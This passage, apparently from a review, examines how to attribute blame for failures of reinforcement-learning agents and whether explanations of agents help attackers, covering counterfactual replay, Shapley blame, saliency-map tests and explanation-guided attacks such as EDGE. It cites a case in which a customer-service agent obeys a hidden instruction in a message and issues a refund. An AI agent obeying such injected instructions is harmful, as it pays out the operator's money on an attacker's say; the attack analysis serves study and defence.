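Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give this procedure a precise form for several agents who each see only part of the situation. In simplified notation, the next situation is a fixed function of the current one, the action and chance:

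$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ stands for everything random at step $t$. If $Y$ is the total reward, the effect of taking $a'$ instead of the recorded action is

$$Y_{a'}(u)-Y(u)$$

Both terms use the same $u$, so a lucky or unlucky draw cannot account for the difference.

Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 points, minus one for each minute the drug is late. That night it was seven minutes late, so it scored 3. At decision 3 it entered a corridor blocked by beds. It turned back and, at decision 7, took a slow detour. Correcting only decision 3 would have made the drug one minute late, a gain of 6 points. Correcting only decision 7 would have saved one minute, a gain of 1 point. Correcting both would also have gained 6, because a robot that never enters the blocked corridor doesn't need a detour.

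The separate gains add up to 7 points, but only 6 could be recovered. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this by averaging what correcting each decision adds over every possible order of making the corrections.

| Order of correction | Added by decision 3 | Added by decision 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 7, then 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 0.5 |

For $n$ decisions, with $v(S)$ as the gain from correcting the set $S$, the share of decision $i$ is

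$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all sets that leave out decision $i$. The shares always add up to the gain from correcting everything, which is 6 here. The Shapley value does not depend on which mistake came first, so decision 7 receives half a point of blame. One could object that it deserves none, since it arose only because of decision 3.

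### Choices that change the answer

"Correcting" a decision means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can greatly change the result. Li and colleagues, who apply the Shapley value to every action in an episode, show this with a perfect 13-step run in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When they compared the run with random actions, nearly every step earned similar credit, because one wrong step could spoil the run. They then compared it with a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door earned almost nothing, since the navigator would have taken them too, and the credit went to the key, the door and some of the steps in the first room.

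The hospital might compare its robot with the previous model, and the family might compare it with a careful porter. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can lead to different divisions of blame, so a forum should ask who chose the comparison and why.

When outcomes depend on chance, success rates can't always show whether a different action would have changed a particular outcome. Suppose two treatments each save half of all patients, and a patient who received the first one has died. The second would also have failed if some patients respond to both treatments and the rest to neither, but it would have worked if every patient responds to exactly one. Both possibilities are consistent with the 50% success rates.

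Researchers deal with this by making assumptions. The 2022 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues uses a class of models that excludes one kind of unintuitive answer. Li and colleagues draw new chance events wherever the replay departs from the record, which would give the patient a 50% chance with the second treatment. Hex has no chance events, so the problem arises there only if the players choose at random.

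The but-for test can also identify the wrong actions as causes. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water, and takes the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin uses the first, and the victim dies. Removing only that action in a replay doesn't save the victim, because the assassin then poisons the water at the second opportunity. The victim survives only if the replay changes both decisions, so under the test the cause of death includes both the poisoning and the later decision *not* to poison.

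Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this absurdity by allowing an action to be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the replay. The later decision fails this condition because the assassin would now see clean water, so it is treated as a background circumstance.

Their definition of responsibility needed a similar correction. An earlier measure gives this assassin a responsibility of only one half, because two actions have to change, but gives 1 to an assassin who would have tried just once, so the more determined assassin counts as half as responsible. Their own measures give 1 in both cases.

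These problems also arise outside hypothetical murder cases. In most simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, the but-for test violated the information condition for three or more of the 12 actions. Correcting this and a related flaw changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

### Sharing the blame among several agents

Blame can also go to whole policies instead of single decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the loss

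$$\Delta=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^b)$$

where $J$ is the average discounted reward, $\pi^*$ the best joint policy and $\pi^b$ the one the agents followed. They then divide $\Delta$ among the agents.

In one of their tests, four agents all choose the wrong action. One way to assign blame is by how much each agent could have improved the outcome by changing its action alone. If any one agent could have prevented the loss, this method blames every agent for all of it. If at least two had to change, it assigns no blame. The second case is a responsibility gap, meaning that something went badly wrong but no single agent could have prevented it. With the Shapley value, the agents' shares of blame add up to exactly the loss in both cases.

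However, an agent can receive more Shapley blame when it behaves better. In another test, one agent steers and a second can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it acted on an accurate picture of the first. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can distribute the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, spare those who contributed nothing and also guarantee that better performance never increases an agent's blame.

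Investigators may also have to estimate the policies from data. In the 2021 experiments, treating the best estimate as certain typically over-blamed an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. A cautious version gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the data, so it never over-blames anyone but leaves more of the loss unassigned. Under-blaming seems the better error when a person's job is at stake, and a forum can still hold the organisation to account for the remainder.

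*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. In one failed case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead chosen drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

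That figure does not make the clinician wholly to blame. About 54% of the effect came through the patient's condition, and the other 46% through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. Clinicians can reasonably foresee the effect on the patient and their own later choices, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. Leaving out the AI's part for this reason puts 73.5% of the blame on the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that the causal assumptions behind such figures often fail in practice, so the figures are unlikely to be accurate to a decimal place.

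The remaining 26.5% of the effect passed through the AI's later responses. If a forum wants someone to answer for that part, it has to turn to the company that supplied the program or the hospital that bought it. The agents in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur, which might make them more careful but does not make them accountable either.

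### A simulator instead of a view inside the network

Investigators can do these calculations without reading the network's activations or weights. They need a simulator of the environment and a way to run the policies, or good estimates of them, in situations that did not occur. The rules of a board game are a perfect simulator, but for a hospital someone has to model the corridors, lifts and staff. Errors in that model lead to errors in how blame is assigned.

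Restoring a recorded situation exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations from a benchmark in which software tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one under a fixed policy. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers, and restoring that too made every copy match the original. The final score was the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the fault. Investigators should therefore replay the episode unchanged and show that it matches the record before they change any decision.

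Researchers now use replay on agents built from language models. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and pays out one step later. A reader of the log would probably blame the payment, though the decision came before it. Shah's method draws a new action at one step from the same policy, reruns the later steps many times, and looks for the last step where a new draw still changes the outcome. In an artificial case that went wrong only if two steps both failed, the steps' Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45 added up to close to the true total of 0.91. The method does not cover real tools with side effects, since nobody can undo a payment to see what would have happened without it.

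Looking inside the network may not make the cause of a failure easier to find. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's internal activations distinguish the step that caused a failure from the others, and found only limited separation. To make the difference easier to detect, they had to train another network on those activations, using a dataset built for the purpose.

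## Whether accountability requires understanding the model

Suppose a water company lets a trained agent run its pumps. Every minute the agent reads pressures, flows and tank levels and chooses which pumps to run. It passed all its tests before release and has worked well for a year. One night it stops two pumps at the same time, the sudden change in pressure bursts a water main, and a street floods. The company has logs of what the agent did, but nobody can say what in the network led it to stop the pumps.

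If understanding is "critical" for accountability, as Lovering and colleagues hold, nobody can properly answer for the flood until someone has explained the network. The most natural argument for this has three premises:

1. To hold anyone to account for a harmful decision, a forum needs an account of that decision.
2. The account has to give the reasons that produced the decision.
3. When a deep reinforcement-learning agent made the decision, only interpretability can supply those reasons.

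Together these would make understanding necessary for accountability, but not sufficient, since a company's engineers could trace a decision through every layer of the network while the company refused to answer questions about it. Understanding a rule also doesn't make it acceptable. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical program for allocating donor organs that is simple and transparent but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

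Few people would dispute the weaker claim that understanding the model helps accountability, but the company could still reply that better logs or more tests would help more for the same money.

### Paying for harm without explaining it

The flooded householders may be able to get compensation without an explanation of the decision. Under strict liability, whoever caused an injury has to pay for it, whatever their reasons and whether or not they were careless. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give the example of American product liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design. The rule puts the burden of inspection and testing on manufacturers, who have the resources and expertise to do it. If a similar rule covered the flood, the householders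 would only have to show that stopping the pumps burst the main. They could use the pressure logs to show this, without examining the network.

Strict liability falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it, but only because his definition includes explaining and justifying. Somebody who cares mostly about compensation and prevention might be content with strict liability, which also gives the company a motive to find the cause, though only as long as finding it is cheaper than paying for floods. That may be tolerable for flooded cellars, but if someone had drowned, most people would want an inquiry as well as compensation.

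Even where strict liability doesn't apply, the law doesn't demand an explanation of every decision. In the United States, a judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but a jury doesn't have to explain why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally think an explanation is due when the decision affected someone else, knowing of an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. The burst main meets all three conditions, so a forum can reasonably ask for an account, though it is less clear what the account has to contain.

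### Reasons that produce a decision and reasons that justify it

What counts as an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who has lung disease and lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to be told about the particles that burning waste releases, while someone who already knows about the particles needs only the address. Similarly, "the agent stopped both pumps at once" may be enough of an explanation for the householders, but an engineer will want to know why the agent did that.

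Philosophers distinguish the motivating reasons why someone acted from the normative reasons that would justify the act. Babic and colleagues argue that automated decisions need only normative reasons. In their view, explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a system, and a reliable and justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody understands it. They compare this to an American appeals court, which checks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what truly motivated the judge.

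Their other comparison is with medicine, where doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain. Patients trust it because of trials and the institutions that oversee them. Insisting on a mechanism can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed the theory was false.

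Both comparisons support using a system that nobody understands, but they are less helpful once it has failed. The appeals court can check the trial judge's written reasons, but the pump agent wrote none. Clinical trials show how often a drug harms people, just as the company's tests showed how often the agent failed. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such evidence cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision.

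Still, a forum can learn a lot from normative reasons. Engineers can work out whether there was any good reason to stop both pumps at that pressure. If there wasn't, the decision was a mistake regardless of how the network reached it, and the forum can question the people who made it possible.

A company may try to escape responsibility by saying that a different version of the software was running, or that someone had interfered with it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe how to rule this out. Their aim is procedural regularity, meaning that every decision came from rules announced beforehand and applied consistently. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment. Before release, the company could publish a short code computed from the network's weights. Inspectors could later confirm that the weights in use at the time of the incident produce the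 same code, without anyone having to interpret the weights or publish them.

Publishing the source code would achieve much less, since in machine learning the code contains the training method, not the rule that training produced. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a bad rule satisfies procedural regularity if it is applied consistently. The commitment would prove that the policy that flooded the street was the same one that had passed the tests.

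A broader objection is that interpretability is only a means to an end, and that people should check for the end directly. If the regulator suspects that the agent neglects poor districts, it can compare the water pressure in rich and poor districts without reading the network. This works when somebody already has a suspicion. In a well-known medical case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed a bed would have been dangerous. Testing the network's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The researchers preferred less accurate models in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. Defenders of black boxes answer that the hospital should have tested the network for its intended use.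 That's good advice, but people don't always know which use will cause trouble.

### Whether people face a lower standard

People often can't give the reasons that produced their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, therefore suspect a double standard, in which critics expect unrealistically much of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this argument after reducing it to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

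The second of those is hard to accept. If a human controller had stopped the pumps and could give only a muddled explanation, the right conclusion might be that controllers also need closer supervision. A forum can also get more information from the agent than from a person. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that software can store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly and is under no social pressure to give a flattering account. It is also routine to rerun the agent's decision from the same state with one input changed, which is impossible with a human controller, so a forum can fairly ask for this. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard outright for two kinds of situation.

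Motivating reasons matter most when a person has to approve what the agent proposes. Suppose the night operator could have vetoed the stop. An operator who sees only "stop pumps 2 and 5" has no basis for approving or rejecting it, and it would be unfair to blame them later for a decision they couldn't assess. If the company wants the operator to share responsibility, it has to give them reasons in time to use them. This is the strongest argument for requiring an explanation, and it applies when the decision is made rather than during the inquiry afterwards. Even then, a normative reason might be enough, such as a warning that stopping both pumps exceeds the safe rate of pressure change.

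### An account from outside the network

The remaining premise is that only interpretability can supply the reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues deny this for the explanations the law usually requires. These must show which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. An investigator can establish all of this by varying the inputs and observing the output. If a lending program's decision changes when only the applicant's race is changed, the court has the explanation it needs, and the lender can find out later whether the data or the algorithm was at fault.

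Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, turned this idea into an exact procedure for agents whose situation consists of a few discrete variables. They measure the distance between two situations as

$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\in N}|x_j-x'_j|+\sum_{j\in C}[x_j\neq x'_j]$$

where $N$ holds the numerical variables, $C$ holds the categories, and the bracket is 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise. Starting from the recorded situation, the program runs the policy on every situation one step away and continues outwards from those in which the action stays the same. The result is a region in which the decision is stable and a list of the smallest changes that would have altered it.

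In a test with a simulated taxi, a trained agent on the passenger's square chose to pick the passenger up. The stable region for that decision contained three situations, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. When the same agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 situations. A half-trained agent that wrongly drove north in the same position had a region of one, so any change would have altered its decision.

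For the pumps, a search like this might establish that the agent would have kept one pump running if the tank had been slightly emptier. This answer is faithful to the policy because it comes from running the policy, but it doesn't explain why the tank level mattered. Some of the situations tested may also never occur in practice. Searching a larger region takes more computation, and the search needs variables that people understand.

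Investigators can also replay the episode, as with the hospital robot, to find out whether the main would have held if the agent had acted differently. Both methods depend on records. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that software records its decisions only if its designers arrange for it, and that it is best to decide in advance which factors people may later ask about. If nobody logged the valve positions, no search can establish whether they mattered. The company shouldn't benefit from the missing records, and courts can already draw conclusions against a party that should have kept the evidence.

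### Safety guarantees and readable policies

Companies can also make some accidents impossible, or nearly so, without understanding the agent. Shielding puts a filter between the agent and the equipment and blocks actions that are too risky. The filter needs a model of the environment, written or approved by people, and a statement of what must not happen. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in situation $s$ over the next $h$ steps as

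$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the probability of an accident in the remaining steps if the safest possible actions follow. Say that stopping both pumps leads nine times in ten to a harmless situation and one time in ten to one where even the safest actions burst the main with probability 0.2. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield blocks the action.

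A shield is typically a huge table of permitted actions, which people find almost as hard to understand as the network. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain it with small decision trees, several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. In their example, a vehicle four metres from an obstacle is set to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, and the second permits only braking because the distance is under five metres. A third display shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed, then after one more step even braking ends in a collision.

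These trees explain why the shield blocked an action, but not why the agent chose it. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. A shield built on a model that left out pressure surges would have let the agent stop both pumps. Even then, the inquiry could ask the person who wrote the model why it left them out.

The company could also have avoided the problem by using a policy that people can read. Saulières lists 54 works that learn such a policy directly, as a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short program, though some of them aimed mainly at performance. Another 34 train a readable imitation of an opaque policy. The imitation is poor evidence after an accident, because it may agree with the original almost everywhere but differ on the night of the flood. Babic and colleagues illustrate this problem with a straight line, which can touch a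 curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues for models that are interpretable from the start and calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. Babic and colleagues answer that for text and images, an equally good simple model is hard to find and may not exist. Both can be right about different tasks. In chess, the more readable program, Stockfish, lost to AlphaZero. But a pumping station has perhaps a few dozen readings, and a rule like "never stop a second pump within a minute of the first" sacrifices little performance. The company should at least have tried a readable policy. Kroll and colleagues treat choosing a system that nobody can interpret over one that people can as a design decision, and so as something to answer for.

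### Explanations that fail when tested

If the company offers an explanation of the network, the forum has to ask whether it is true. One of the most common kinds of explanation is the saliency map, which colours the parts of the input that most affect the output. To make one, researchers may blur a small patch of a game screen, measure how much the network's preferences change, and repeat this across the screen.

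In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game itself instead of blurring the picture.

The best-known example concerns Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and because the saliency map is bright around the tunnel, observers conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

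In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Researchers froze the score, reset it, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the saliency hardly changed. Correlations between the changes in reward and in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score, which should have been irrelevant, but they did not show how the agent used it.

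The third explanation was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance was at most weakly related to its saliency, and moving the enemies made almost no difference. People had seen the pattern because they expected it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. They tested one type of agent on two games, so the results don't show that every map is misleading, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who presents one to an inquiry.

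Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that an explanation of a deep network can be plausible, confident and wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism to check it against. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor. Engineers know exactly how that chip works, but the methods found patterns that looked meaningful and missed how it was organised. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console, which used a close relative of the same chip, so that researchers can test methods for explaining networks on it. Their copy reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. So far they have shown only that such tests are feasible, and a console is not a trained agent, but a method that fails on the console would deserve little trust in court.

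An explanation can fail a test even when nobody knows the full mechanism, as the explanation of the Breakout tunnel did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that a forum could use. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the parts it names, and if training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Blurred screens fail the second condition because the agent never saw any in training. The Sokoban experiments by Bush and colleagues come closer to meeting the first, since writing a different route into the agent's activations usually made the agent take it. So interpretability can produce explanations that stand up to testing, though at present only for small agents and particular behaviours.

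### How an explanation can shield an operator

An untested explanation can be worse than none because it can shift the blame. If the water company published a saliency map highlighting one pressure sensor and announced that the agent "responded to an unusual reading", the public would suspect the sensor's manufacturer or the agent, and ask fewer questions about the company.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision can shift blame from a program's designers to the program itself or to the people it affects. People assign blame partly by looking at someone's reasons, so a program that appears to give reasons looks like something that can deserve blame. Explanations can also make the people affected seem to have been in control. For example, an applicant who hears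 that a larger income would have secured the loan may appear responsible for not having one. Designers choose what the explanation contains, so they can use both effects deliberately, which the paper, following an earlier account, calls agency laundering.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments Lima and colleagues cite found that people blame algorithms for harm and rely too much on explanations, but they don't show that an explanation takes blame off the designer. Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use. They recommend systems that are interpretable by design, and records of the human decisions at every stage, from commissioning the system to investigating its failures. Such records make it harder for a company to offer a picture of the network in place of an account of what its staff did.

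### Who can be asked what about the burst main

A forum can learn most of what it needs to know about the flood without an explanation of the network. It can ask the water company to prove that the policy in use was the one that passed the tests, to hand over the logs, and to say why no simple limit prevented two pumps from stopping together. It can also ask why the company chose an opaque policy over a readable one and what it gained by doing so. It can't reasonably demand that the company identify the cause inside the network if no existing method could find it. However, the company can't defend giving such an agent unlimited control of the pumps by saying that nobody could have known.

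The firm that trained the agent has to explain the reward, simulator and tests it used. If the simulator left out pressure surges, the agent could not have learned that stopping two pumps was dangerous. That would be a good explanation of the accident, and investigators could find it in the simulator's documentation. They could test it by adding surges, retraining the agent and checking whether it still stops both pumps.

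The night operator can be asked about alarms and procedures, but not why the agent acted as it did, or why they failed to overrule it within seconds when the display gave no reasons for its actions. The householders should have to show only that the pumps caused the flood. If they also had to find the fault in the network, the company would be best protected by not understanding the network itself.

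It is harder to tell whether the agent has other faults of the same kind. A search around the recorded situation covers only similar situations, and further tests cover only what somebody thinks to test. The agent might misjudge tank levels in a way that affects hundreds of situations that look nothing like the night of the flood. Understanding the network could reveal faults that these methods miss, by tracing the mistake to a representation that the agent also uses elsewhere. Current interpretability methods can occasionally do this for a single chess position, but they can't yet certify that a network is free of such faults. Until they can, a regulator that wants this assurance will have to limit what the agent may do to the pumps.

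## How knowledge of an agent's workings helps an attacker

An attacker might also get hold of whatever the water company tells the regulator about its pump agent. The logs show how the agent behaves, a search around the night of the flood finds the tank levels at which its decision changes, and a study of the network might identify a situation that the agent misjudges. Lovering and colleagues worry about that last kind of knowledge. The harm it could do depends on what the attacker could have found out anyway, and on whether knowing more about an agent makes it easier to beat.

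### What an attacker may have

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker's knowledge of a trained agent can come from five sources, listed here roughly from least to most access:

1. Observed behaviour: the attacker watches the agent or plays against it. This is black-box access.
2. Queries: the attacker can run the agent's network on any input and read the output, for example to learn which move it would make in a position that never arose. This is gray-box access.
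3. Explanations: a developer, an auditor or a software tool tells the attacker which inputs or moments mattered, or which concept the agent handles badly.
4. Activations: the attacker sees the numbers inside the network while it computes a decision.
5. Weights: the attacker has the network itself and can compute its outputs and activations for any input. Access to activations or weights is white-box access.

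Gray-box access is more common than it sounds. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that an attacker has it whenever they can run a copy of the agent, as anyone can with a commercial or open-source Go program. Explanations are harder to rank in this order, because some give an attacker almost nothing useful and others reveal as much as the weights would.

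An attacker with only black-box access can often attack more effectively by training a copy of the agent. They record what the agent does, train their own network to do the same, and look for inputs that fool the copy. These inputs often fool the original too. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on teams of agents that doesn't need a copy, for attackers with too little data to train one. In several tasks, it matched or beat the attacks that used a copy.

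### How much the best opponent could gain

To judge what knowledge is worth to an attacker, one needs a measure of how badly the agent could lose. Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent gains over the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In simplified notation, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ on one side of the game is

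$$v^*-\min_{\pi'}v(\pi,\pi')$$

where $v(\pi,\pi')$ is the agent's average result against the opponent $\pi'$, and $v^*$ is the value of the game. The minimum runs over all possible opponents. For a whole game, Timbers and colleagues average the figures for the two sides.

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. No other strategy does better, and the value of the game is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

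In a large game nobody can find the best opponent, because an exact calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible play. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for limit hold'em, a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. Hidden information makes even tiny boards difficult. In one version of Dark Hex, where the players can't see each other's pieces, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could do the exact calculation only for boards up to 3×3.

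Researchers therefore train an opponent and measure how much it wins. The best possible opponent would win at least as much, so the result is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The Hex agent's games against MoHex also give a lower bound. The agent wins 92% of the games in which it moves first, so its exploitability when moving first is at least 0.08, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. MoHex doesn't set traps for this particular agent, and an opponent that did might win more often.

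An attack gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, and that bound can be far too low. Timbers and colleagues fixed the agent's policy, which turned the game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the attacker. The attacker's tree search used that policy to predict the agent's replies. In two small games where they knew the exact exploitability, an attacker with a neural network found between 86% and 97% of it. In a larger poker game, against a player who always calls, their attacker found only 69%.

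A simpler method built for poker found 99% in that last case because its rule of thumb exactly matched the opponent's behavior. The rule did not fit a player who chose at random, and against that player the simpler method found 65% while the trained attacker found 99%. Correct assumptions about an opponent can help an attacker a lot, but it can do worse with wrong assumptions than by learning from scratch.

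Disclosure can't raise an agent's exploitability, which depends only on the agent and the game, but it can affect whether an attacker finds a winning strategy and how much work this takes. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring that work as well as exploitability. A chess agent that loses only to one very clever line of play is maximally exploitable, as is one that always resigns, even though the first plays good chess. To learn whether explanations help attackers, researchers should therefore measure how many games or training steps the explanations save them.

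### Finding the decisive moments from outside

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, used one set of explanations both to attack agents and to repair them. EDGE is a method for finding the time steps that decide whether an agent wins. It works from a record of past episodes, each with its states, the agent's actions and the final reward:

1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns each time step and each episode into a list of numbers.
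2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, computes a value $f_t$ for each time step $t$. It takes into account how similar the time steps are to one another and how similar whole episodes are.
3. A linear formula predicts the final reward from these values:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t f_t$$

The weight $w_t$ indicates how important step $t$ is to the result. The basic version uses the same weights for every episode, so it describes what usually decides the agent's games. For games with only a few possible results, a similar formula gives the probability of each result.

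Anyone who can record enough of an agent's games, including the full state at each step, can build an EDGE explanation, because EDGE doesn't use the agent's network or its value estimates. A developer therefore can't prevent this kind of analysis by disclosing nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and on two games between simulated bodies. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. The explanations looked sensible. In a Pong game that the agent won, EDGE picked out the moments when the agent hit a ball that its opponent could barely reach. In a game the agent lost, it picked out the last few steps, when the agent was out of position and missed.

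To attack the agent, the researchers collected 2,000 episodes that it had won and found the 30 time steps that were most often critical. They then forced it to take a random action at each of those steps in 500 new games.

To repair the agent, they replayed each lost episode up to ten times, with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever this turned a loss into a win, they stored the states and the random actions in a look-up table. The patched agent follows the table when it reaches one of those states and otherwise acts as before.

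Guo and colleagues also tried a defence against a hostile opponent in You-Shall-Not-Pass. Earlier researchers had trained a blocker that wins by deliberately falling, which somehow makes the runner fall too. EDGE gave the steps with this behaviour the highest weights in games the runner lost, and lower weights in games it won. Guo and colleagues therefore hid the blocker from the runner at those steps.

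The table shows the average change in the agent's win rate over three runs, in percentage points.

| Use of the explanation | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: random actions at critical steps | −65.5 | −35.1 | −43.5 |
| Repair: look-up table | +2.8 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| Defence: blinding at critical steps | – | +35.3 | – |

EDGE's advantage over other explanation methods was large only in Pong, where attacks guided by four alternatives cut the win rate by 20 to 30 points. In each of the other games, the best alternative came within about two points of EDGE. The main comparison leaves out an attack at 30 randomly chosen steps, so it can't separate the damage due to knowing when to attack from the damage that disrupting the agent at any 30 steps would cause.

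### Why the attack looks so much stronger than the repair

Because the attacker controls the victim's actions, the table is not a fair basis for concluding that explanations help attackers at least ten times as much as defenders. Wang and colleagues remark of a different attack that anyone who can force an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Similarly, someone who can make a Pong agent move at random 30 times a game has little need of an explanation to beat it.

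The repair is also crude, because it applies only when the agent reaches a state almost identical to one in the table, and it copies random actions that worked once. With some of the other explanation methods, it lowered the win rate, by as much as 3.7 points in Pong. A well-trained agent may also have few losses left to prevent, while an attack can spoil any of its wins. Retraining the agent on the critical situations would better test what a defender can do.

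Blinding the runner to the blocker at certain moments gives a fairer picture, because it responds to an opponent that controls only its own body. It gained about as many points as the forced actions lost in the same game. But it works against one known trick, and a blinded runner may do worse against a blocker that stays on its feet.

In their survey of explainable deep reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues report that attacks guided by more faithful explanations are more effective, and that a later method could substantially reduce an agent's reward by attacking only 10% of its time steps. They therefore advise caution about making explanation systems public where safety is critical or agents compete.

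The link between faithfulness and damage is partly a matter of definition, though. To measure how faithful an explanation is, Guo and colleagues take the longest run of consecutive steps among those it marks as important, replace the agent's actions there with random ones, and compute

$$\log p_l-\log p_d$$

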